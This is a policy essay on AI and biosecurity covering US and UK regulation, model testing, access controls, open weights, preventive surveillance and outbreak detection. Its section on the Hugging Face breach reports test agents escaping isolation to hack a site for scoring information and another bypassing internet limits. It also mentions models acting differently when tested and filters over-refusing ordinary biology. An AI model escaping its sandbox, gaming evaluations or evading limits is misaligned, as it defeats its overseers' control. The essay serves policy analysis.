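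The order is also of limited use for biology. Whether it covers a model depends on a classified test of cyber abilities, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). A model that was very helpful to a bioweapons programme but mediocre at hacking might not be covered. The administration completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't check how it works.

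On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general. The companies promised to monitor their models for biological, chemical and cyber dangers, and to keep an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works. They also promised to hire an external auditor and to have an independent committee of the board oversee the results.

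The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It may still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices and might pursue a company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it. Companies that keep the accord could also face antitrust claims, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

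On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. A federal task force that Trump created on 4 October should report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time.

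Congress could make these promises compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require independent audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports from developers that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power to suspend internal use matters because a company may run a dangerous model for months before selling it.

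The bill's original version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the other sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses in November and may go ahead without him, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Like the DNA screening bills, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends.

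### What government testers can find out

Two public bodies test leading models, mostly by agreement with the developers: Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to testing by CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

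Government testers have some advantages over a company's own staff. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists access to classified intelligence, expertise in defence against biological weapons, and secure computers. Testers who know from secret records why past weapons programmes failed can judge whether a model's advice would have helped those programmes. Government testers can also run the same tests on every company's models, which would make the results easier to compare than those from developers' own tests.

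Testers can show that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to do it, but it is much harder to show that a model is safe. AISI found in 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took "unsanctioned" actions during safety tests, such as hacking a website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. When testers find nothing, they may have prompted the model poorly or run out of time. Some models also recognize tests and may behave differently in them, and a model can become more capable after release when users connect it to better tools.

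Tests of safeguards are also limited by the number of attempts they include. If testers try 300 times to get past a filter and fail every time, they can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is far below. A filter with a 1% failure rate would pass such a test about one time in 20, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. An attacker who makes 100 attempts against that filter has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the testers are as inventive as the attacker.

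A developer can reduce an attacker's chances by closing the account after the first few suspicious requests. Monitoring is therefore about as important as the filter, but it works only while the model stays on the developer's servers.

Neither AISI nor CAISI can stop a developer from releasing a model. Their findings influence developers who want to keep a good relationship with the government or fear bad publicity. OpenAI has called for compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder suspects that the proposal reflects business interests as well as real concern, since large companies could afford the process more easily than smaller rivals.

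### Filters and vetted users

Stricter filters also block more legitimate work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that blocked many ordinary biology questions. An update in August cut those mistaken refusals by about 85%, Hindustan Times reports. A law that punished only dangerous answers would push companies back towards refusing too much, which would hamper medical researchers most.

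One alternative is to check the user as well as the question, as DNA suppliers do. In September, Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists access to more of its models' biological abilities. OpenAI has a similar programme for developers of pandemic-preparedness tools. Vetting lets a vaccine researcher ask questions that a filter would block, but it gives the company considerable say over who can do advanced biology.

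Vetting is weakest against states. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic disclosed five cases from the previous nine months in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic did not take the cases as evidence of an imminent attack, but it concluded that state actors "routinely evade our access controls" and that detecting misuse requires checking users' institutions and retaining some user data. Its account is useful but one-sided, because nobody outside the company can say how many cases it missed.

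### The Hugging Face breach

Filters and vetting restrict who else may use a model, so they are enough only if the developer controls it. Events in July 2026 cast doubt on that control. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They seem to have been looking mainly for information on how the evaluators scored the test.

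Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had attacked three other organizations during tests.

The delay exposes a weakness in every law that requires incident reports, since a developer can report only what it has noticed. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Rules could address this by requiring developers to keep detailed logs of what their agents do and to give victims a quick way to ask whether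 an attack came from those agents.

American officials are considering compulsory reports too. Jay Clayton, who heads the federal task force, gave the example of Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) quotes him rejecting the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its maker: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

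It is unclear how far the EU's AI Act applies to these incidents, because some lawyers read it as covering only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the European market (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If courts accept this reading, the Commission can punish a company after a failed test causes damage but has little say over how the company runs the test. The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Newsit (*Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*).

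Both companies paused some training after the breaches. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, and the company then paused nearly all training and testing in which its most capable models used outside tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

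These pauses show that leading developers can stop, even at considerable expense. But the companies decided when to stop and restart, and OpenAI's first pause did not prevent the September incident. A law such as the FRONTIER Act would give part of that decision to someone who does not lose money by waiting.

The breaches involved computers, and an escaped agent cannot grow a virus on its own, so the connection with biology is indirect. A company that took a week to recognize its agents' attack on a well-known website might take longer to notice an agent quietly gathering biological information for a user.

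### Why the rules miss biological design tools

Laws written for chatbots are poorly suited to biological design tools. A university laboratory can build such a tool on a modest budget and publish it for anyone to use. Even Evo 2, one of the largest, took only about a fifth of the computing needed to reach the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The act also wouldn't count Evo 2 as a general-purpose model, because it works only with DNA and doesn't perform a wide range of tasks, so lowering the threshold would not be enough to cover it.

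In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10^23 calculations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. Evo 2 would have exceeded it by a factor of about 20. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even the biological threshold would have missed many specialized protein models, and one low enough to include them would also cover a great many harmless academic projects.

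A small model trained on the right measurements of a human virus may be more dangerous than a large one trained on plant genomes, so a better rule would be based on a model's training data and what it can predict. Developers could answer a few questions about both before training, and only models whose answers raised concern would need a full assessment. Bettelheim and Owens report a warning from researchers at several universities that developers often release new biological models without even a basic safety check.

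Public funders could make such a check a condition of their grants, as the American government now does with DNA screening. This would quickly cover most universities but, like the DNA requirement, would leave out private companies.

### Withholding data and grading access

As a precaution, the developers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data, so the model performs poorly on them. This also makes it less useful to people who design vaccines against human viruses. The exclusion only partly protects a published model, because many viral genomes are in public databases and further training can restore some of what the developers left out.

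Withholding data works better when few people have them. The university researchers worry most about data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or escapes immunity. Scientists can infer little about those traits from a genome sequence alone. Measuring them takes skilled people, secure laboratories and often years of work, so new data of this kind are scarcer than the computing power needed to learn from them and may be the closest thing to a chokepoint in AI for biology.

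Under a system of *graded access*, most biological data would stay open to everyone. Users would have to identify themselves to get more sensitive data. Only vetted researchers could use the small amount that links genes to dangerous traits, and they would analyse it on a secure computer without taking copies away. Deciding what belongs in the most restricted grade is hard, because health agencies need the same data and slow approval during an outbreak could lead to deaths. Restricting data that thousands of people have already downloaded would also be pointless.

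British ministers are weighing whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and research institutions with large collections of genomes, The Straits Times reports. Britain has also founded an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' money helps pay for expertise the government lacks, but they are an awkward source of funds because the lab's advice may lead to rules for them.

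Developers can also give users different levels of access to a model. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, people could use it only through a website that limited what they could do. Many scientists objected that they could not check its results or build on them. Six months later the company released the code and let academics apply for the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This suggests that scientists will accept an application process more readily than a restricted website, at least for a tool as useful as AlphaFold.

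DeepMind has since tested SynthID Bio, still a proof of concept, which puts a hidden watermark in the protein designs that such tools produce. The watermark remains in the physical molecule. A DNA supplier or an investigator could then recognize the protein as AI-designed even if it resembled nothing on a list. But only cooperative developers will add the watermark, and an attacker would look for a tool that doesn't add it.

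### The dispute over open weights

Many biological models and some strong chatbots have open weights. Defenders of open weights point out that outside researchers can examine these models for flaws without asking the developer's permission. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and a laboratory in a poor country can adapt one cheaply. If leading models stayed closed, a few companies would decide which scientists could use them and on what terms. Defenders also argue that an open model's danger should be judged by what it adds to textbooks, search engines and existing models, which may be very little.

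The main objection to releasing a model's weights openly is that nobody can recall them. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its chatbot can quickly fix the filter or shut the chatbot down. But people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely, remove its safeguards cheaply and use it without monitoring. A developer that holds back a harmless model can still release it a few months later, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous one.

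This is a strong argument for caution with a model near a dangerous threshold, but a weak one against open models in general. It is also a reason to modify a model as an attacker would and test it before release. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open gpt-oss models, retraining them to be as helpful as possible with biology, and concluded that they still fell short of its "High" level. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that language models trained this way resisted later attempts to teach them the missing biology much better than models with ordinary safeguards. However, the filtered models could still use such information when a user supplied it in the question.

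A country can enforce such tests only on developers within its reach. Some of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, and The Decoder describes these models as not far behind the American leaders. Compulsory testing could keep them off the American market, but an individual could still download one from abroad. Restrictions on American developers may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months rather than prevent it.

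Closed models usually acquire an ability months before open ones, so a closed model that crosses a biological threshold is a warning that an open one may follow, and a government can use the months between to prepare. The warning is most useful if officials have already decided what it should trigger, such as mandatory screening of private buyers' DNA orders or a larger stock of protective equipment, because both take longer to arrange than copying a model does.

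## Monitoring people who might cause a catastrophe

Filters on AI models and checks on DNA orders flag people who look suspicious, and somebody then has to decide what to do about them. *Preventive policing* means detecting and stopping harmful acts before they happen. Governments need it most against people whom punishment would not deter.

To stop someone from causing a catastrophe, a government needs evidence that distinguishes preparation from innocent activity, a way to collect it, people who can interpret it, and the power to act in time. Preparing a biological attack probably takes weeks or months, which gives the police a chance to intervene, but much of the work looks like ordinary biology.

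### Bostrom's high-tech panopticon

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom describes what complete preventive policing might look like. He calls it the "High-tech Panopticon", after an eighteenth-century prison design in which one guard could watch any inmate.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a hypothetical surveillance system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the video and sound in real time. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

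Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He thinks the system might even save money by reducing ordinary crime.

Bostrom describes the monitoring system to show what it would take to stop people whom no threat can deter, and he does not say that anyone should build it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. If any one of them could destroy a city with materials found everywhere, the police would have to catch all of them before they acted.

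Bostrom's worry that treaties would come too late also applies to monitoring. A system like this would take years to build, but governments might have only hours or days of warning, for example if a blogger explained how anyone could misuse a new laboratory result. Governments could therefore build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom concedes that this would make oppression more likely, since a government that wanted to abuse the system would only have to switch it on.

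Bostrom's argument depends on mass destruction being easy. It is not yet easy with biology, as the laboratory trial with novices showed. Bostrom also lists much narrower measures for biology, such as background checks on staff in some laboratories and licences for amateur biologists.

### Why most alarms would be false

When dangerous people are very rare, even a very good test flags mostly harmless people. Suppose that ten people in a population of a million are planning an attack, and that a test flags 99% of dangerous people and clears 99% of harmless ones. The test would probably flag all ten plotters, but it would also flag about 10,000 harmless people. Only about one flagged person in 1,000 would be dangerous.

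Spending 40 hours on each case would take about 400,000 hours, or more than 200 investigators working for a year. Bostrom imagines that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Jailing people based on this test alone would put ten times that many innocent people in jail for each plotter.

The table compares this with the same test applied to 5,000 buyers of some sensitive material. The numbers are made up.

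| Who takes the test | Dangerous people among them | Harmless people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 members of the public | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5,000 buyers, if two of the ten plotters need the material | 2 | 50 | 1 in 26 |
| 5,000 buyers, if they are no more dangerous than anyone else | 0.05 on average | 50 | 1 in 1,000 |

Fifty false alarms are few enough to check properly, often by calling the buyer's employer. But a flag helps identify plotters only if they are more common among buyers than in the general public. A government should therefore monitor materials or services that an attacker would find hard to do without. Even then, the check in this example misses eight of the ten plotters because they never buy the material.

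A second test would help too. If it were also 99% accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, it would reduce the 10,000 false alarms among the public to about 100, and roughly one in 11 of the people who failed both tests would be dangerous.

Nobody has a test that accurately identifies people who might cause a catastrophe. After the anthrax letters of 2001, a federal judge authorized a panel of experts to study the main suspect's mental health. None of the panel's members believed that a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). A government could measure how many harmless people a test flags, but there have been too few bioterrorists to measure how many it would catch. Looking for unusual actions, such as ordering dangerous DNA without a good explanation, seems safer than looking for a type of person.

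### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo should have been easier to notice than a lone plotter. According to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996), it had about 50,000 members (most of them in Russia), more than $1 billion in assets, and offices in New York and Moscow. The police learned only later that it had acquired more than 100 tons of chemical ingredients.

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

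The authorities had several warnings before the Tokyo attack. In June 1994 the cult used sarin in the city of Matsumoto, eventually killing eight people, but the police first suspected a local man whose wife was one of the victims. Later that year the police found traces of sarin production in soil near one of the cult's compounds. They were preparing to raid the cult when it attacked Tokyo, apparently to disrupt the raid.

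Several things had slowed the Japanese authorities. Aum was a legally recognized religious organization, and officials were wary of interfering with religion because of the state's abuses before 1945. Regional police forces investigated separate crimes in their own areas. Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until after the Tokyo attack. The police already had much of the information they needed, so combining it and acting sooner would probably have helped more than collecting additional information about the whole population.

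The cult's biological weapons programme was harder to detect. In 1993 neighbours complained about a smell from one of its buildings in Tokyo. Officials took a sample, but years passed before anyone identified anthrax bacteria in it. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from interviews with members, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on these interviews, as NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* explains.

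Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed despite the cult's money, staff and motivation. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes this as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than many people claim. But the failure also left the police with no successful biological attack to investigate. With a more capable group, they might not get another chance to prevent a catastrophe after the first attack.

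### The 2001 anthrax letters

The government had already vetted the person the FBI eventually suspected of sending the anthrax letters. In September and October 2001, somebody mailed at least five envelopes containing anthrax to two senators and several news organizations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that over seven years investigators spent more than 600,000 hours on the anthrax case, conducted over 10,000 interviews and examined more than 1,000 possible suspects.

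One of these was Steven Hatfill, who had worked at USAMRIID, the Army's infectious-disease institute, and had had access to the same strain of anthrax. He had also filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats anthrax, though he had an infection that could explain them. By August 2002 the FBI's interest in him was widely known. Genetic analysis later led investigators to a single flask, kept in laboratories at the institute that he had never had access to, and they ruled him out. In 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million. When investigators examine a thousand people, a few innocent ones are likely to have several suspicious things in common with the culprit.

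The flask was in the care of Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the letters. He died before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from.

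If the FBI was right, an ordinary background check might have prevented the attack. The panel on Ivins's mental health found that he had revealed a dangerous side to a psychiatrist about a year before the institute hired him in 1980. He gave her name on official forms, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records, CBS News reports. The panel concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance, and so from access to anthrax. He did not lose his laboratory access until November 2007, after the FBI had searched his home, according to a news report reproduced by Rutgers NJMS, a medical school.

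The panel's conclusion calls for caution. Its chairman had been an FBI consultant during the investigation (ABC News, 2011), and its members knew whom the FBI blamed when they read the records. Most people with a mental illness never harm anyone, and scientists who expect treatment to end their careers may avoid it. A separate panel, led by defence and health officials, recommended that people who work with dangerous pathogens have security checks every three years instead of every five, and that the checks include some mental-health information that the FBI was not allowed to use. More frequent checks are affordable because they cover relatively few people, but the use of mental-health information needs careful limits.

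### Who watches for warning signs now

AI companies can see some warning signs that no police force could. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which disclosed five cases of possible biological misuse, describes an example. In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a virus. Investigators looked further because the work was to take place at a military institute. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The company banned the accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities, but the platform's operator was back within days.

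Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states. Even in this narrow group, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science. The investigators also found intent hard to judge, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its five cases meant any harm. It gives the example of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of the programme's thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work, so checking people for bad intentions would have missed them.

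A company can close an account but cannot search a home or arrest anyone, so serious cases have to reach the authorities. DNA suppliers face the same limit, and since 2010 the US health department has advised them to report suspicious orders to the FBI, which can compare a report with what it already knows about the customer. The November 2026 screening policy should produce more reports, but they help only if the FBI has people who can assess them quickly.

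Border checks are weaker. American agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. The article attributes past successes more to luck than to design. It also warns that some legitimate researchers break transport rules to avoid delays, so an agent who finds an unlabelled tube has to work out both what is in it and whether its owner is dangerous or just a researcher trying to save time.

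Britain's domestic intelligence agency, MI5, has opened an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which works with the police and cyber agencies. In a speech on 13 October 2026, MI5's head, Ken McCallum, said he gave more weight to biological weapons than to any other way people could misuse AI, though he described the danger as "not yet realised". The radio station LBC, in *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, reports that he was worried about unsophisticated terrorists gaining new abilities and about AI producing new pathogens.

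McCallum's warning carries some weight because MI5 sees secret evidence, and because he said plainly that the danger has not materialized. But MI5 has to balance new work on AI against its work on other threats. Cases involving foreign states have quadrupled in ten years, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

### Objections and safeguards

The most serious objection to monitoring is that governments may use it against their opponents. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. Anthropic describes a case from Mali in which a customer, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The platform can identify people by their voices, flag those who use encryption and place individuals on watch lists. The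 customer had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local computers and did not need the account to operate.

Monitoring can also discourage useful research. A virologist who fears an investigation may avoid asking an AI company's model a legitimate question, or may ask an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The company can then no longer monitor its most knowledgeable users, and a vaccine project may get worse help.

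Another problem with private monitoring is that the US Constitution's limits on searches bind the government but generally not a company that reads its own customers' messages. A customer whom the company bans by mistake may be able to appeal only to the company. But if the government orders a company to search, courts may treat the company as an agent of the state, and the constitutional limits can then apply.

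Where a warrant is required, police must show a judge evidence about a particular person before they search. An alarm that is right once in 26 times would probably not be enough for a warrant, but it would justify a supplier asking for a reference. Authorities could therefore begin with mild steps and use stronger powers only as the evidence grows. Because this takes time, the law also needs an emergency procedure in which a judge reviews the decision soon after it is made.

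Narrow scope means collecting data only for a stated purpose. Bostrom's argument supports the ability to stop acts that almost everyone condemns, not to enforce every law. A government that followed it could limit monitoring to mass-casualty weapons and forbid using the data in tax or immigration cases. The government would be strongly tempted to widen the purpose, because real plots are so rare that the system would seem to produce nothing for years.

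Independent reviewers could check whether agencies and companies keep to these limits. They would need access to the records, including those of cases that investigators dropped, and could publish the number of false alarms without revealing methods. They should not answer to the agency they review. The Malian platform shows how easily the people who run a system can remove a safeguard that exists only in its software.

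Privacy-preserving screening reduces how much anyone sees of a DNA order. SecureDNA, a free screening service, uses cryptography to compare an order with its list of dangerous sequences without reading the order. Customers can keep commercial designs secret, and the service does not have to publish its list. But the method can only show that an order matches something dangerous. Someone still has to identify the customer and ask why they want it.

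## Detecting outbreaks early and limiting their spread

Monitoring people will not stop every attacker, and it does nothing about accidents or new natural diseases. Finding an outbreak early and slowing its spread help in all of these cases, even if nobody learns where the pathogen came from. These tasks are the last two parts of Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend*. The first part, "Delay", means making an attack harder to carry out, for example by screening DNA orders, so that governments have time to build detection and defense.

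### What a few days are worth

If infections double every three days, a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings (2^3.3 ≈ 10), or ten days. Detecting an outbreak when 0.1% of the population has been infected, instead of 1%, therefore gains about ten days. In a country of 60 million people, the response would start at 60,000 infections instead of 600,000. If infections doubled only every ten days, the same improvement would gain about a month. Delays in testing samples reduce the gain.

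The Democratic Republic of the Congo lost about a month this way in 2026, during an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of several related viruses that cause Ebola. A laboratory in Bunia tested the first samples on 30 April and got negative results because its standard machine could not detect that virus, according to WXXI News' *Ebola testing has improved in DRC, but still isn't nearly enough* (2026). Specialists in Kinshasa, hundreds of miles away, found the virus in mid-May. allAfrica's *Ebola* reports that two of the early samples took 7 and 11 days to get there and were not kept cold throughout the journey. People in the affected area had also been slow to report the illness, partly because some thought it was mystical.

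By the end of November the country had recorded 12,254 cases and 6,025 deaths, according to allAfrica's *Trial of Experimental Vaccine Against Deadly Bundibugyo Strain Begins*. The lost month explains only part of this, since violence has also kept health workers away from patients. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) shows that 264 of the 372 deaths reported in one two-week period happened outside treatment centres, which suggests that many patients were still not getting care in time and that detection has to continue after an outbreak is known.

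Scientists had known about the Bundibugyo virus for nearly two decades, and tests for it existed. In *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, the epidemiologist Jennifer Nuzzo (2026) argues that if the world struggles to deploy tests for a known virus, it is unlikely to cope with a new one. She recommends tests that cover whole families of viruses and more sequencing laboratories in each region.

### Sequencing wastewater and samples from travellers

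Most tests look for a particular pathogen. *Metagenomic sequencing* instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software sorts the fragments by comparing them with known organisms, and analysts can look for anything that is new, shows signs of engineering or becomes more common each week. In principle, this can reveal a virus that nobody thought to test for.

Testing wastewater is attractive because one sample covers thousands of people, including those without symptoms and those who never see a doctor. But most of the genetic material in wastewater comes from bacteria, which makes viruses harder to detect. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for pathogen early detection* (2023), Grimm and colleagues at SecureBio estimated how much of the Covid-19 virus such sequencing would find if 1% of people caught it in a week. Their estimates ranged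 from less than one to more than 200 viral fragments per billion sequenced, depending on whose data they used.

That range makes the cost hard to predict. If a laboratory can read a billion fragments for $2,000, doing so every day at 20 sites would cost about $15 million a year, plus staff and transport. The virus would be obvious at 200 fragments per billion, but at one per billion analysts could easily mistake it for contamination and would need far more sequencing to be sure. Testing for a list of known pathogens is cheaper. In 2023 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave the company Verily a five-year, $38 million contract for such testing.

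Testing travellers can reveal a disease as it enters a country. Since 2021 the CDC has run a programme that collects nasal swabs from volunteers arriving at airports. Wegrzyn and colleagues (2022) found that the programme detected one new form of the Omicron variant a week before anyone else in the United States reported it, and a second form 43 days before. In a later trial at New York's JFK airport, 65 of 80 wastewater samples from aircraft contained the Covid-19 virus. The sampling worked in both cases, but the laboratories already knew which virus to look for. The Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organization, wants similar wastewater monitoring at British airports.

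Britain has put more effort into hospitals. Eighteen National Health Service sites now use metagenomic sequencing on patients with severe respiratory illness, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July. They diagnose patients in an average of seven hours, compared with two or three days for standard tests. This helps patients immediately, so the service is useful even in years without a new disease. But it can only find an outbreak once somebody is ill enough to go to hospital. The government has also set up wastewater sampling at 31 sites, but that work targeted 12 chosen pathogens and could miss an unfamiliar one, as the machine in Bunia did.

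Wastewater sequencing would probably help most against what Esvelt calls a stealth pandemic, in which a virus spreads widely before people become seriously ill. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981. Doctors would quickly notice a fast and deadly virus without wastewater data, and the main problem would be protecting people from it.

Officials also have to decide in advance how they will respond to an alarm. An unusual genetic sequence in sewage that hasn't been linked to any illness could justify collecting more samples, testing patients nearby and starting work on a diagnostic test, but it is weak grounds for closing an airport.

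### How partial measures combine

The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and shrinks when it falls below 1.

Suppose R is 3. Masks that halve transmission would reduce it to 1.5, and cleaner air that prevents 40% of infections would reduce it to 1.8. With either measure alone, the outbreak would still grow, but together they would reduce R to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and it would shrink. The table shows what the same two measures would do to more contagious diseases. A generation is one round of infection, from a group of patients to the people they infect.

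| R without measures | R with both measures | New cases in the fifth generation, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 590 |
| 4 | 1.2 | about 2,500 |
| 6 | 1.8 | about 18,900 |

An R of 0.9 is only just low enough to end the outbreak, so those 1,000 people would still lead to about 9,000 further infections. If a third measure cut transmission by another 20%, R would fall to 0.72 and further infections to about 2,600.

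This multiplication assumes that the measures work independently, as did the earlier arithmetic for layers of safeguards. But people who refuse masks may also spend more time in crowded rooms, and filtering a room's air does little to protect two people talking face to face. Families also infect each other at home, where few people wear masks. The real reduction could therefore be smaller than calculated.

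### Protective masks

An N95 mask must filter out at least 95% of very small test particles. Reusable respirators, which have a flexible rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters, can filter out more and last for years. Both protect the wearer much less if they fit badly.

Trials of masks in everyday life have had weaker results. The largest, by Abaluck and colleagues (2022), covered about 340,000 adults in 600 villages in Bangladesh. Free masks and encouragement raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic Covid infections fell by about 9%. A 2023 review by the research network Cochrane combined the available trials and found little or no clear benefit from surgical masks, though Cochrane's editor-in-chief said the results were inconclusive.

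These trials mostly measured the effect of encouraging people to wear masks, and many participants did not wear them. They are good evidence that a mask campaign is unlikely to halve transmission. The 9% reduction found in Bangladesh would lower an R of 3 only to about 2.7. The trials are much weaker evidence about well-fitted respirators worn by people who know that the disease kills a third of its victims, and nobody has run a trial under those conditions.

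Esvelt's main proposal is to give good respirators to the workers who keep food, water, electricity and hospitals going. This seems a better goal than masks for everyone, because people can survive a long period at home only if those services continue. At an assumed $30 each, respirators for 50 million workers would cost $1.5 billion. Workers would also need training and fitting beforehand.

### Cleaner indoor air

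Buildings can remove airborne germs by bringing in outdoor air, filtering indoor air or treating it with ultraviolet light. Unlike masks, these methods do not require everyone to cooperate every day, and they also reduce ordinary colds and flu.

A study of more than 10,000 classrooms in the Italian region of Marche found about 74% fewer Covid infections among pupils in classrooms with mechanical ventilation. But only about 300 classrooms had it, and they were not chosen at random, so those schools may have differed in other ways.

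*Far-ultraviolet light*, usually with a wavelength of 222 nanometres, damages microbes but barely gets through the outer layer of skin or the surface of the eye, so lamps can run while people are in the room. Eadie and colleagues (2022) continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber, and the lamps reduced the number in the air by 98.4%. To do the same, ventilation would have needed to replace all the air another 184 times an hour. Hospital rooms typically have 6 to 12 air changes an hour.

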